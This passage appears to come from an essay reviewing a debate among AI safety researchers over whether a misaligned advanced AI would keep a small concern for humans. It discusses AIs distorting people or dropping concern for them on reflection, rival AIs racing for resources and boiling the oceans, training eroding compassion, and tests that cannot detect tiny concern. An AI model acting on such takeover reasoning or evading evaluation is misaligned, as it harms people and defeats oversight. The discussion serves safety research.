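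Soares worries more about harm that nobody objects to. People might approve of each change an AI offered and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start, like a teenager who could make a foolish philosophy permanent. Christiano replies that an AI can avoid killing people without a perfect theory of what they would want on reflection. Christiano has the better argument about survival, and Soares said the exchange had moved him somewhat towards expecting an AI to keep people and distort them instead of killing them. But people might not choose to live that way.

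### Whether concern survives reflection

A mind that can examine and change its own motives might decide to discard its concern for people. Soares imagines an AI that is nice only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. If it noticed that it ignored people it could not see, it could become consistent by caring about them too, or by ceasing to care about anyone. Singer's argument for impartiality also leaves both options open. Thinking about animals led Singer to extend his concern to them and some followers of Descartes to withdraw theirs.

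Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thinks an advanced AI's idea of kindness might change so that it no longer covers humans. People once worried about what the gods wanted, but most modern people don't think it cruel to ignore those gods, because they no longer think the word refers to anything. Habryka suspects that an AI could come to see "existing weak agents" as a similarly confused category. It might conclude that it would be kinder to create new beings that suited its ideals better than humans do.

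Christiano does not believe that humans would abandon nearly all their kindness towards existing beings if they had long enough to think. Greenblatt also finds it implausible that most people, after reflection, would choose to kill others who wanted to go on living. He adds that minds may commit to agreements before they finish reflecting. Nobody has observed a mind that can rewrite its own motives, so both sides are extrapolating from people, who lack that ability.

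### Competition and further training

Competition could remove concern for people even if no AI chose to give it up. If many AIs compete for resources and build successors, those that use no resources on people will grow faster. But the disadvantage is tiny if the concern is very small. Suppose two AIs each expand from one star towards a billion trillion stars, which takes 70 doublings. If one grows a millionth more slowly because it uses some resources on people, it will end up only about 0.005 per cent smaller than the other.

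The danger is greater at the beginning, while the factories are still on Earth. If rival AIs heated the planet until the oceans boiled, an AI that wanted to save people would have to build shelters for billions. A millionth of its income might not pay for that, and an AI that spent much more could fall behind its rivals. Greenblatt lists this kind of race, among AIs that cannot coordinate, as one way a small motive to save people could fail to protect them.

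A related problem is that developers go on training a model after it becomes clever. Christiano thinks this threatens the model's kindness only if training penalises it. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiment gives some reason to doubt this. Their small model scored much lower for compassion towards animals after further training on ordinary instructions, none of which obviously penalised compassion, though its gains in compassion towards people lasted better. The test measured what the model wrote, not its motives, but the result suggests that training can weaken a tendency just by failing to reinforce it.

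A concern too small to hurt a model's performance in training would also be very hard to detect. Developers cannot give a model control of vast resources to see whether it would set aside a trillionth of them for people. In any test they could run, a model with that little concern might behave exactly like one with none.
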